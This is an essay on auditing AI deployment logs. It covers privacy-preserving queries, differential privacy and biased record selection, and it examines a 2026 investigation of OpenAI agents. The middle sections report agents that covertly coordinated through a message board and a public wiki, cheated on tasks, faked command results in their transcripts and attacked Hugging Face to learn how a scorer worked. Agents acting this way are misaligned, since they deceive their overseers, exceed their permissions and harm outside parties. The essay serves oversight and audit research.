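Anthropic hired a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the pilot's results. The team had two weeks and failed, though it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. It worked only from the published results and planted no conversations. Anthropic considers planting impractical because the company reveals the sampling dates only after a study, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample of a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's design in advance.

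Anthropic is probably right that this would be a poor way to learn about one person in a sample drawn from all of Claude's users. But an audit might cover only one pharmacy chain's customers in one week. There may be only a few thousand such conversations, and an attacker could easily guess the dates. Someone who wanted to know about Marta's health could chat with the same bot.

### Running the auditor's own code

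With remote execution, the auditor writes the program and can ask more complicated questions than a list of keywords allows. For the pharmacy, the program could find every conversation in which the leaflet warned against a double dose, check whether the chatbot then recommended one, and compare the results across model versions.

The best-known software for this is PySyft, made by the nonprofit OpenMined. *Syft 0.5* (2021) describes the basic design. The data stays with its owner, and the researcher writes commands that refer to it without being able to open it. The owner approves or refuses each request for a result, by hand or through an automatic rule. The owner also supplies mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but invented contents, so the researcher can test the code.

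The owner needs to check the code, because a program could copy Marta's message into its output or hide it in the digits of a number.

OpenMined tried this on real company data for the Christchurch Call. Governments and technology companies set up the Call after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook. One of the Call's aims is to find out whether recommendation algorithms lead people to extremist content. In a project that ended in November 2023, four outside researchers studied records from LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion.

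*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a study of Dailymotion's recommendation algorithm. Dailymotion loaded data that matched each video's title and tags with how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm favored sexually suggestive videos, and they wrote and explained the code. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

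*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) reports that the researchers' queries at LinkedIn covered 70 million occasions when the algorithm had ranked posts for someone's feed. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations. The researchers never saw the underlying records, and Beers and Toner write that this spared both sides a long legal review.

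*OpenMined*, an entry in the UK government's catalogue of AI assurance techniques, goes too far in presenting the project as proof that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. According to the same entry, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. Recommendation records are also much simpler than chat logs, because each one has a few fixed fields. Mock data can show a programmer what the columns are, but not all the ways people describe a missed tablet. To handle conversations, the auditor's program would probably have to call an AI classifier, whose mistakes would affect the audit's results.

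The companies could also refuse any question, as they could in all of OpenMined's deployments up to then. Beers and Toner suggest that the law could require companies to allow important research they would prefer to decline.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, raise a different objection, that an owner who reads all the auditor's code learns exactly what the auditor is testing. A provider that sees a program counting double doses could fix that one fault before the next audit and leave similar ones unfixed. Bucknall and colleagues add that outside evaluators have little leverage to get better terms, because their work depends on voluntary agreements that the company can abandon without penalty.

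OpenMined's later trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran a model and a set of biology questions inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. This kept the evaluator's questions from Anthropic, although Anthropic could still read the evaluation code. The trial used public stand-ins for both the model and the questions, and it tested the model's answers, so it did not involve deployment logs.

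### Noise and rare incidents

Even counts can reveal something about one person. Suppose the provider reports that 4,012 customers asked the pharmacy's chatbot about blood pressure on 3 November and, in a second answer, that 4,011 customers outside Lund did. The two answers show that one customer in Lund asked. Someone who knows that Marta lives there and uses the service could guess that it was her. A rule against publishing small numbers would not prevent this, since both numbers are large.

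Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer, and it gives a mathematical limit on what the answer can reveal. Let *M* be the procedure that produces the noisy answer, and let *x* and *x′* be two sets of logs that differ by one conversation. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *E* of possible answers,

*Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ*

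At ε = 0.1, *e^ε* is about 1.105. If δ is zero, any answer is at most about 10.5% more likely when Marta's conversation is in the logs than when it is missing. A smaller ε gives more privacy. δ is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails, and simple counts don't need it.

The usual way to protect a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero. Its scale is *Δ/ε*, where *Δ* is the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the answer. Adding or removing one conversation changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1 the scale is 1/0.1 = 10, and the noise stays within 30 of zero about 95% of the time.

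An error of 30 is less than 0.1% of a true count of 40,000 and does no harm, but if the true count is 3, the published figure might be 25 or −18. Better statistics can't fix this, because adding three conversations applies the limit three times, so any published answer is at most *e^0.3*, or about 1.35, times as likely after three incidents as after none. An auditor looking for a handful of very serious failures will learn almost nothing from such a count.

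The auditor also can't get around the noise by repeating the question. If the provider added fresh noise each time, the average of 100 answers would have a typical error of about 1.4 instead of 14, which would begin to reveal both the three incidents and Marta's presence in the logs. Each query's ε therefore counts toward a total limit set by the provider, called the privacy budget. With a budget of 1 and queries at 0.1 each, the auditor can ask ten questions and then has to stop, even if the tenth answer needs follow-up.

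Anthropic's tool, Clio, gives no such guarantee, but Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) does. It starts from Clio's design and adds noise when it forms clusters and measures their size. For each conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each summary from the top keywords without seeing any conversation. Someone who plants instructions in a conversation can therefore change only a few keywords.

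This formal protection removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those of a similar system that had no formal protection. At the loosest setting, with an ε of 10 for clustering and 5 for keywords, Urania covered 72% of the topics that the other system covered. With an ε of 2 for clustering and 1 for keywords, it covered only 8%. Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. At an ε of 25, which gives very little protection, the attack was right 48% of the time with Claude models, down from 100% against Clio.

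Tucker-Ray and colleagues later kept the total ε for their whole study of Gemini to 0.04 or less. They could still describe broad patterns in 2.1 million conversations, although they say the noise ruled out precise comparisons for measures such as prompt length. Their guarantee applies to a single conversation rather than a person. Someone with 100 conversations in the sample would have an effective ε of up to 4, a much weaker guarantee because *e^4* is about 55. Liu and colleagues list protection for a user's whole history as an open problem.

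### When a query is enough

The three studies in Anthropic's pilot covered about 750,000 private conversations, and nobody outside the company read any of them. Users would probably mind being counted in a statistic much less than having a stranger read what they wrote. Provider-run queries also scale well once the questions are ready. If an auditor has a clear question about something that happens often, such as how many people ask a chatbot for legal advice, having the provider run the query is usually better than handing over the logs.

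Having the provider run the search works less well for an investigation, where one answer tends to raise more questions. Suppose the auditor learns from a classifier that the pharmacy's chatbot recommended a double dose 500 times. Some of those customers may have been taking a medicine for which that advice was correct, or may have already asked their doctor. Running a separate query for each possibility might use up some of the privacy budget, while reading 20 of the conversations might be enough to tell.

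The parties can fix part of this by also letting the auditor read a small random sample with personal details removed. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged about 10,000 of a million conversations, and 90 of those contained bad advice. If the auditor read 400 of the flagged conversations, only about four would contain bad advice, and the auditor would know within a few days that almost all 10,000 were false alarms. This would expose at most 400 users, while handing over the logs would expose everyone in the million conversations.

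## What happens when the audited company chooses the records

Before an auditor can read any logs, someone has to search for them. That person chooses the questions, the dates, the record stores to search, and the search terms. They also decide which results to pass on and sometimes which tools the auditor can use to read them. If they work for the audited company, each of these choices can bias the finding, even when everyone involved is honest.

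Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot recommended a double dose 500 times after the provider installed a new version on 28 October. The provider searches only the November logs, which leaves out 100 cases from October. It searches its main log store but forgets a separate one for the pharmacy's phone app, which holds another 100. Its search terms are in English, so they miss the half of the remaining 300 cases in which the customer wrote in Swedish. Staff then drop 50 answers in which the chatbot also told the customer to ask a pharmacist, because they don't consider those harmful. Finally, the AI model that the auditor uses to read the remaining 100 overlooks ten. The auditor counts 90 cases, or 18% of the real number, and the provider could give an innocent reason for every step.

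Losing records doesn't always distort a finding. Let *p* be the true share of harmful conversations, *s₁* the share of harmful conversations that reach the auditor, and *s₀* the share of harmless ones that do. The auditor will find a rate of

*p′ = p s₁ / (p s₁ + (1 − p) s₀)*

If *s₁* and *s₀* are equal, *p′* equals *p*, and the auditor gets the right rate from fewer records. If the harm is rare, *p′* is roughly *p* multiplied by *s₁/s₀*. In the example, *s₁* is 0.18. If 60% of the harmless conversations fall within the dates and stores that the provider searched, *s₀* is 0.6, and the auditor will conclude that double doses were less than a third as common as they really were.

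A dishonest company would try to make *s₁* small, but an honest one can do so by accident when the cause of the harm also makes the records harder to find. For example, if the chatbot gives worse advice in Swedish, it will make most of its mistakes in conversations that English search terms miss.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The investigation of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 shows these choices in unusual detail because the investigators published a history of what they received and when. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a program through a particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in Artifactory, the system from which they downloaded software packages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts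 AI models and datasets.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. On 29 July it agreed terms with METR and with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

### Which dates and which questions

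OpenAI decided that the investigation would cover 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and made their last significant attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. Those limits are reasonable for a study of the attack itself, but almost all the records were from 7 July or later. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the window as 7 to 13 July. The investigators saw one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced its copy of Artifactory and so erased the earlier messages. OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps from the rest of that period.

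The weeks before 7 July matter for judging whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack. According to OpenAI's own report, agents began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory on 12 May, and an internal team noticed them around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI took Artifactory offline after an outage in early July, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. It concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

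The alert of 27 June fell within the period the investigators covered, but they couldn't examine how OpenAI handled it because the effectiveness of its safeguards was out of scope. The public therefore has only the company's account of what its staff knew before the attack.

The end date excluded events that may be more serious. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes OpenAI's statement that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July, and points out that the investigation didn't cover what happened next. The excluded days also affect the evidence from inside the window, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time the agents may have been able to edit it. METR thought it unlikely that they had edited it, but had no transcripts from those days to check.

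METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigators to answer. Six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the ExploitGym test contributed to the agents' behavior.

The first six resembled questions METR had already publicly proposed for incidents like this one. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and allow deeper investigation of the most serious. But the agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal. The investigators did not study whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior.

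As a result, even if every answer in the report is correct, readers learn that the test contributed to the agents' behavior but not whether OpenAI's training did. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The investigators couldn't pursue this because it was out of scope.

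### Three sets of transcripts

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for data, and what they received changed a great deal between visits.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI found them | Message-board entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Search for signs of intrusion | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day |
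| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | As before | 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 more, overlapping with the first set | One text pattern | 1.2 million |

OpenAI explained during the second visit how it had found the first 285. It had searched for signs of steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the flaws the agents had exploited. This is a reasonable way for a security team to find out how intruders got in. But the investigators also had to explain how 1,200 agents cooperated, and about 500 of those never joined the attack. Because the search favored agents that took part, the investigators couldn't have used its results to estimate what share of agents joined.

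The list of signs included the address of the message board. A search for transcripts containing any of the signs should therefore have returned more than a thousand, as the later search did. Something else must have narrowed the results, perhaps a rule that several signs had to appear together.

After the first visit, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how OpenAI had put the data together or how complete it was. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data that would settle this. They also offered to go ahead with the data they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that reconstructing the rest would take substantial extra time.

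During the second visit, the investigators traced a sample of messages to the agents that had written them and found that most of those agents were missing from the investigators' set of transcripts. They reported this in their draft of 7 August. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and on 12 August estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the investigators back to work with a more complete set it had collected.

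OpenAI deserves credit for repeating the test, reporting an embarrassing result and supplying the missing records. But good intentions weren't enough to ensure complete records. The first set omitted about 70% of the relevant activity, even though the company had invited the investigators and was answering their questions. If the investigators hadn't run their own test, or if OpenAI had said it had no time for another visit, the published report would have been based on those incomplete records.

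The last search was much simpler. OpenAI took the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address followed by "zz", which agents put at the start of their messages so their messages would be listed first. This produced 1,074 transcripts from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. METR had proposed a similar process. An outsider can easily understand such a rule and work out what it would miss, such as agents that used only another channel or were working on a different test.

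Together, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, so the second search missed around 100 of the first 285. METR estimated that the combined set held a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

### What the last set changed

After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. All the graphs in the final report and most of its analysis come from the third visit. Once the investigators had nearly all the transcripts, they could see which agent had written a message, which agents had read it and what they did next. They could then sort the messages by project and work out the order of events.

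The word "PHASEONE" appeared all over the message board, and the investigators had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. During the third visit they learned that it was usually the name of an agent that had organized much of the work. They also discovered that some agents had faked the results of commands in their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

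The investigation also changed the public account of the agents' motives. After OpenAI's first announcement, reporters wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's report still emphasizes that the agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Without the transcripts, outsiders would have had little reason to doubt that explanation.

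### Places that nobody searched

A search can also fail because it covers the wrong place. The 1.2 million message-board entries came from one part of Artifactory, which held about 20 million files and folders. OpenAI gave the investigators the entries that began with "zz". They examined the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that these were not messages, although most seemed to come from agents trying to cheat.

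Agents had also communicated through other parts of Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the part it copied held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned messages within Artifactory. METR found the estimate consistent with its understanding but did not check it carefully.

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found another message board by searching the open web. The Next Web reports that they traced more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, to OpenAI agents that had been sharing ways to cheat on tasks there since May. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks, but the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

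METR's report could not have included this, because May was outside the dates it covered and the investigators had no mandate to look for a wider pattern. The discovery suggests those limits mattered. Outsiders don't always need a company's records, but they found these messages only because the agents had left them on a public website.

### Why the auditor still needs the company's engineers

The company's staff should still be involved in the audit. The investigators spoke in some depth with about nine OpenAI researchers, partly to understand how the company had built the data sets, and would have had trouble doing the work without that help.

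The transcripts gave the approximate times at which each agent started and stopped but not the time of each action. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those times with the time and computing power it had. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had checked a clock, filling in times for the actions in between. OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions so that the investigators could check their method. The estimates for those 20 were within a few minutes, close enough to work out which agents had joined the attack and when.

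The news publishers suing OpenAI had a similar problem when the company told them it had no documentation covering all the fields in its logs. In both cases, the people who best understood the records worked for the company being examined.

The company's engineers can explain where the records are and what the fields mean, and the auditor can then write the search. The engineers run it and report how many records it matched before anyone removes any. The auditor still depends on the engineers' explanation, so it helps to ask more than one of them separately. The third visit came close to this arrangement, since OpenAI's search followed a process much like the one METR had outlined, though getting there took two weeks and two drafts.

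### Reading the transcripts with OpenAI's model

Most of the transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the model free of charge, and they estimate their usage was worth about $400,000. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents.

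OpenAI controlled how fast the investigators could use the model. It raised the limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. If the average transcript held five million tokens, a single pass through 1,300 transcripts would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set for different kinds of behavior. At the first limit, these would have taken over 32 hours of a two-day visit. A company could therefore hinder an audit by setting a low limit, even if it handed over every record.

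Even at the higher speed, the investigators had little time to read the analysis from some of the searches, including the one for agents that evaded security checks.

The investigators' analysis agents also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

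METR saw no specific sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have caught a lie. The worry is reasonable because Sol had just cooperated with other agents on activity it knew was out of bounds. An auditor could reduce the risk by having another developer's model read the same transcripts, then reading the passages where the two models disagree. OpenAI would probably not want to send raw reasoning to a competitor, but an auditor could run a downloadable model on OpenAI's machines. That model might make the same kinds of mistakes as Sol, though it would have less reason to protect the agents.

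### The model they could not question

The investigators could not use the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

With the model locked away, the investigators could only read what the agents had done and thought. To test an explanation, they would have had to run the model again under different conditions. For instance, they could have given it solvable tasks to see whether it still joined the attack, or removed the messages from other agents. Locking away a model that has broken into another company may well be prudent, but OpenAI could have allowed such tests in a sealed environment with no network connection, which would have addressed most of the safety concern.

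### What OpenAI removed from the report

Under the agreement, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work even if OpenAI objected to the description. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR stated at the front of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text.

The visible cuts are mostly about OpenAI's research. OpenAI removed the size of the agents' budgets, some information about how it trained and used the internal model, and details of how often the agents' computers reset. It also removed part of the name of the most important organizing agent, which appears in the report as "PHASEONE[big]". The investigators' private version quoted over 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim passages, so the investigators had to paraphrase others,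 sometimes without being sure what the original meant.

The investigators also changed the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to other comments from OpenAI. These changes may matter more than the cuts, because readers can see that a passage is missing but not that a sentence used to be blunter. Some were probably improvements, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems and could correct mistakes. Readers could have judged the changes for themselves if METR had published its drafts of 7 and 19 August alongside the final report, with the trade secrets removed.

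Before OpenAI released its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, METR reviewed the company's tests of whether criminals could make the model more dangerous by training it further. OpenAI set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope. METR published a post about the review in October (METR, 2025), but a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit the text to OpenAI for approval first.

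### What the critics say and how the investigators answer

In September 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have limited an independent audit. The letter, published by his office in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed access to data from only one week. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested. According to METR's timeline, OpenAI initially chose not to provide the broader data that METR proposed on 3 August, but provided most of the data in a revised request less than two weeks later.

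Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, object that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to produce documents and testimony and can work with groups such as METR. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings, but this doesn't address their objection, because CrowdStrike also had OpenAI's consent.

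According to Fortune (2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, says the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that the makers of aircraft and nuclear systems also want to protect their intellectual property, but outsiders still get access to those systems.

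Crash investigation is a good comparison, partly because the manufacturer takes part. The US National Transportation Safety Board needs the manufacturer's engineers for their knowledge of the aircraft, but the board decides what to investigate, can issue subpoenas and writes the report itself. Under a similar body, OpenAI's engineers would have been just as useful as they were to METR, but the company would have lost its control over the dates and the wording.

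The investigators do not claim that kind of independence. They write that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies, that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that these considerations affected their judgment calls while drafting and negotiating the redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and they took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. In a separate summary, METR thanked OpenAI for the transcripts and called the arrangement "an excellent precedent".

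Both sides seem partly right. The report is probably reliable on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, since the investigators had most of the records and tested how complete they were. OpenAI had no legal duty to give them access. But the investigators' reasons for accepting the terms will apply again after the next incident, and a company that knows this can expect the same terms. The arrangement sets an excellent precedent only if the next company also agrees to two more visits.

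In a letter from Representative Casar's office (2026), some members of Congress asked OpenAI to publish the incident logs so that anyone could check them, and to answer a list of questions by 24 August. Publication would have removed OpenAI's control over who could read the records, but it would not have been safe because the agents had posted working attack methods and private data from Hugging Face on the message board. An investigator with legal powers could read that material without publishing it.

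### How accountants rank evidence from the audited firm

Financial auditors have long worked with records that the audited company prepares, under rules designed for the possibility that those records are wrong. The standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, treats evidence from a knowledgeable outsider as more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company. It also ranks evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence that arrives through someone else, and original documents above copies. Asking the company's staff is not enough by itself. An auditor who relies on something the company has produced, such as a list of unpaid invoices, must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to make it so.

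The evidence in the Hugging Face investigation can be ranked the same way. OpenAI's assurance that the investigators were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July ranks lowest, because it is an answer from the company's staff. The first 285 transcripts come next, since they are like a list of invoices that a company draws up by its own method. The 1,196 transcripts rank highest because, although OpenAI produced them too, the investigators knew the method and tested the result.

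The best evidence by this standard came from Hugging Face, which had its own records of the attack and published a technical account on 29 July. Forlini notes that this account included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, while OpenAI's account was almost entirely text. METR used Hugging Face's account for some technical details of the attack. Hugging Face also reported cutting off the agents on 13 July, which supported OpenAI's end date.

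When auditors write to a bank to confirm a company's balance, they are supposed to send the letter and receive the reply without the company's involvement. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had listed as cash in Asian banks probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that for several years its auditor, EY, had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee for some of the money, without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held it.

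A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance, but AI auditors often have no outside party to ask. Most conversations involve only a user and a provider, and contacting the user would be unwelcome. When a business such as a pharmacy chain keeps its own log of its chatbot's conversations, an auditor could ask it how many took place in November and compare the answer with the provider's count. If the provider had forgotten to include conversations from the phone app, its count would be lower.

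If a client significantly limits the scope of a financial audit, the auditor should ordinarily decline to give an opinion on the accounts. An accountant can still do a narrower job, known as an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The client and the accountant agree in advance on which checks to make, and the accountant reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. The Hugging Face investigation was closer to this than to an audit, and METR called its answers to the seven questions preliminary. Readers who see the word "independent" in the title may assume that someone has checked the company as a whole.

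### The missing half of Facebook's American users

A company can accidentally leave out half the records it shares, as Facebook did with data it prepared for researchers. Through a program called Social Science One, Facebook had agreed to give academics data on how people saw and shared links. The researchers used it to study topics such as the spread of misinformation. They believed that the American figures covered all of Facebook's users in the country, but about half were missing.

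In September 2021, The New York Times reported that the data Facebook had given researchers covered only about half of its U.S. users. Facebook had left out people whose political leanings it couldn't infer from the pages they followed. The company apologized to the researchers and blamed a technical error, which it said did not affect the data for other countries.

The missing half were the users who showed the least interest in political pages, so a study of political links would have covered a more political population than the researchers realized. Suppose political news made up 12% of the links seen by the half whose leanings Facebook could infer and 4% of those seen by the missing half, and both halves saw equal numbers of links. The true figure would be 8%, but the researchers would have found 12%. A larger sample from the same data would have made them more confident in the 12% figure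 without correcting it.

Researchers had been using the data set for well over a year, but nothing in it revealed the problem. Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed it when he compared the figures with a report on the most widely viewed posts that Facebook had published that August. The figures should have roughly matched the report, but they did not. Facebook had produced both, but it had prepared the report for the public in a different way, so the report did not contain the same mistake.

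## Testing whether the records are complete

Fabio Giglietto found the users missing from Facebook's data by comparing two sources that should have agreed. An auditor of deployment logs needs to set up similar comparisons deliberately, because a log with missing records usually looks the same as a complete one.

### Gaps that leave no trace

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm says a person approves each of these emails that has an attachment. The agent's log for March lists three such emails and passes its integrity checks, since it has a valid signature and each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one. But the mail server, which handles all the firm's outgoing email, recorded four such emails from the agent's account.

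Zhao also proves that this is a general limit. Two versions of March could be identical except that in one, the agent sent an extra email without approval and left it out of its log. The log would be the same in both, so an auditor could not tell from it which version happened. If the list of approvals is complete, one unapproved email disproves the firm's claim, but to confirm the claim, the auditor needs a record that somebody else keeps.

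Logs also lose records by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which several processes wrote to one log at the same time. The log silently lost about 10% of its records with two writers and 31% with eight.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) studies harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and write their logs. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. These rejections left gaps in the logs of 19 of the 28 runs in one set, yet those logs all looked complete.

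### Tracing messages to the agents that wrote them

Accountants test for missing entries by taking records from outside the books, such as a supplier's delivery notes, and checking that each delivery appears in the accounts. If they started from the accounts and looked for the deliveries, they would learn whether the recorded purchases happened but not whether any had been left out.

The Hugging Face investigators randomly sampled 100 messages posted between 7 and 13 July on the message board that OpenAI's agents had used, excluding file fragments. An analysis agent then searched all 1,300 transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each message. According to METR, it found the exact action for 93 messages, only the agent for six, and neither for one.

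Five of the six messages have an explanation. Three appeared after their author's transcript had stopped, one of them three and a half hours later. Two came from an agent that had lost part of its history when its computer reset and later reasoned about seeing messages it didn't remember sending.

A sample of 100 leaves some doubt about the other messages. If the set contained the authors of a share *p* of all messages, the chance of finding the author of at least 99 in 100 would be

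*p¹⁰⁰ + 100p⁹⁹(1 − p)*

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.953. The investigators could therefore be 95% confident that the set covered the people who wrote at least 95% of the messages. The same method gives a lower limit of about 87% for the 93 exact matches.

METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Those are reasonable estimates, since the sample gave 99% and 93%, but the sample alone supports only slightly lower figures. METR separately estimated that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the transcript figure. If the investigators had traced 1,000 messages with the same results, the 87% lower bound on transcript coverage would have risen to about 91%, and the extra work would have been mostly computing time.

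The earlier version of this test, on the first 285 transcripts, used too small a sample to be conclusive. Fifteen of the 100 sampled messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three to their authors. If the transcripts had covered half of such messages, the investigators would have traced three or fewer less than 2% of the time. But when OpenAI searched more carefully, it traced six of the 15, and a set that covered half would give six or fewer about 30% of the time. OpenAI settled the question by drawing 2,000 messages, picking out about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and tracing 25% of them.

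If the search misses an author who is in the set, the set looks less complete than it is, which is the safer mistake. Naming the wrong author makes the set look more complete than it is, and the investigators' analysis agents have invented findings in other tasks. A person can check each match fairly quickly, because it points to one place in one transcript.

This test also depends on the list it starts from. OpenAI supplied the copy of the message board, which covered only one of the channels the agents used. Because the investigators sampled messages, agents that wrote more had more influence on the result. About 1,200 agents wrote over 60,000 messages, so if 100 quiet agents had posted once each and all their transcripts were missing, the share of messages with a known author would have dropped by less than 0.2 percentage points. An auditor worried about quiet agents could sample names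 on the board instead of messages. For the attack, Hugging Face's records of the intrusion would make a better starting list, since OpenAI had no part in writing them.

### Reading a sample of what the search rejected

For most questions, auditors have no outside list to check the records against. Nobody has the names of everyone the pharmacy's chatbot told to take a double dose, for example. Lawyers have the same problem when they search a company's email for evidence, so they read a random sample of the documents the search rejected. They call this elusion testing because it measures the elusion rate, the share of rejected documents that are relevant.

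American courts sometimes require a party to test a sample of the documents its search rejected. In a patent dispute, a 2023 order made one party, Deal Genius, redo some of its email searches and then test a sample of the documents they had missed, according to the decision on FindLaw. Sidley, a law firm, explains that the rejected documents also include those that matched the search terms but that the searching party then judged irrelevant. An auditor should insist on the same definition. Otherwise the sample would never include the double-dose answers that the provider's staff dropped because the chatbot had also mentioned a pharmacist.

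Suppose a provider searches 20 million conversations for harmful medical advice and finds 5,000. The auditor draws 3,000 at random from the rest, reads them and finds three more. Let *F* be the number of relevant records the search found, *N* the number it rejected and *e* the elusion rate. Then

*recall = F / (F + eN)*

A search can miss most harmful conversations even when its elusion rate is only three in 3,000, or 0.1%. Applied to the 20 million conversations the search did not return, that rate implies it missed about 20,000 harmful ones. It found 5,000, so its recall was about 20%.

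That estimate rests on three conversations, so it is rough. The true number of missed conversations could easily be as low as 4,000 or as high as 58,000, which puts recall between 55% and 8%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that single estimates mislead most when the sampled pile is large and relevant documents are rare, as they are here, and recommends giving a range.

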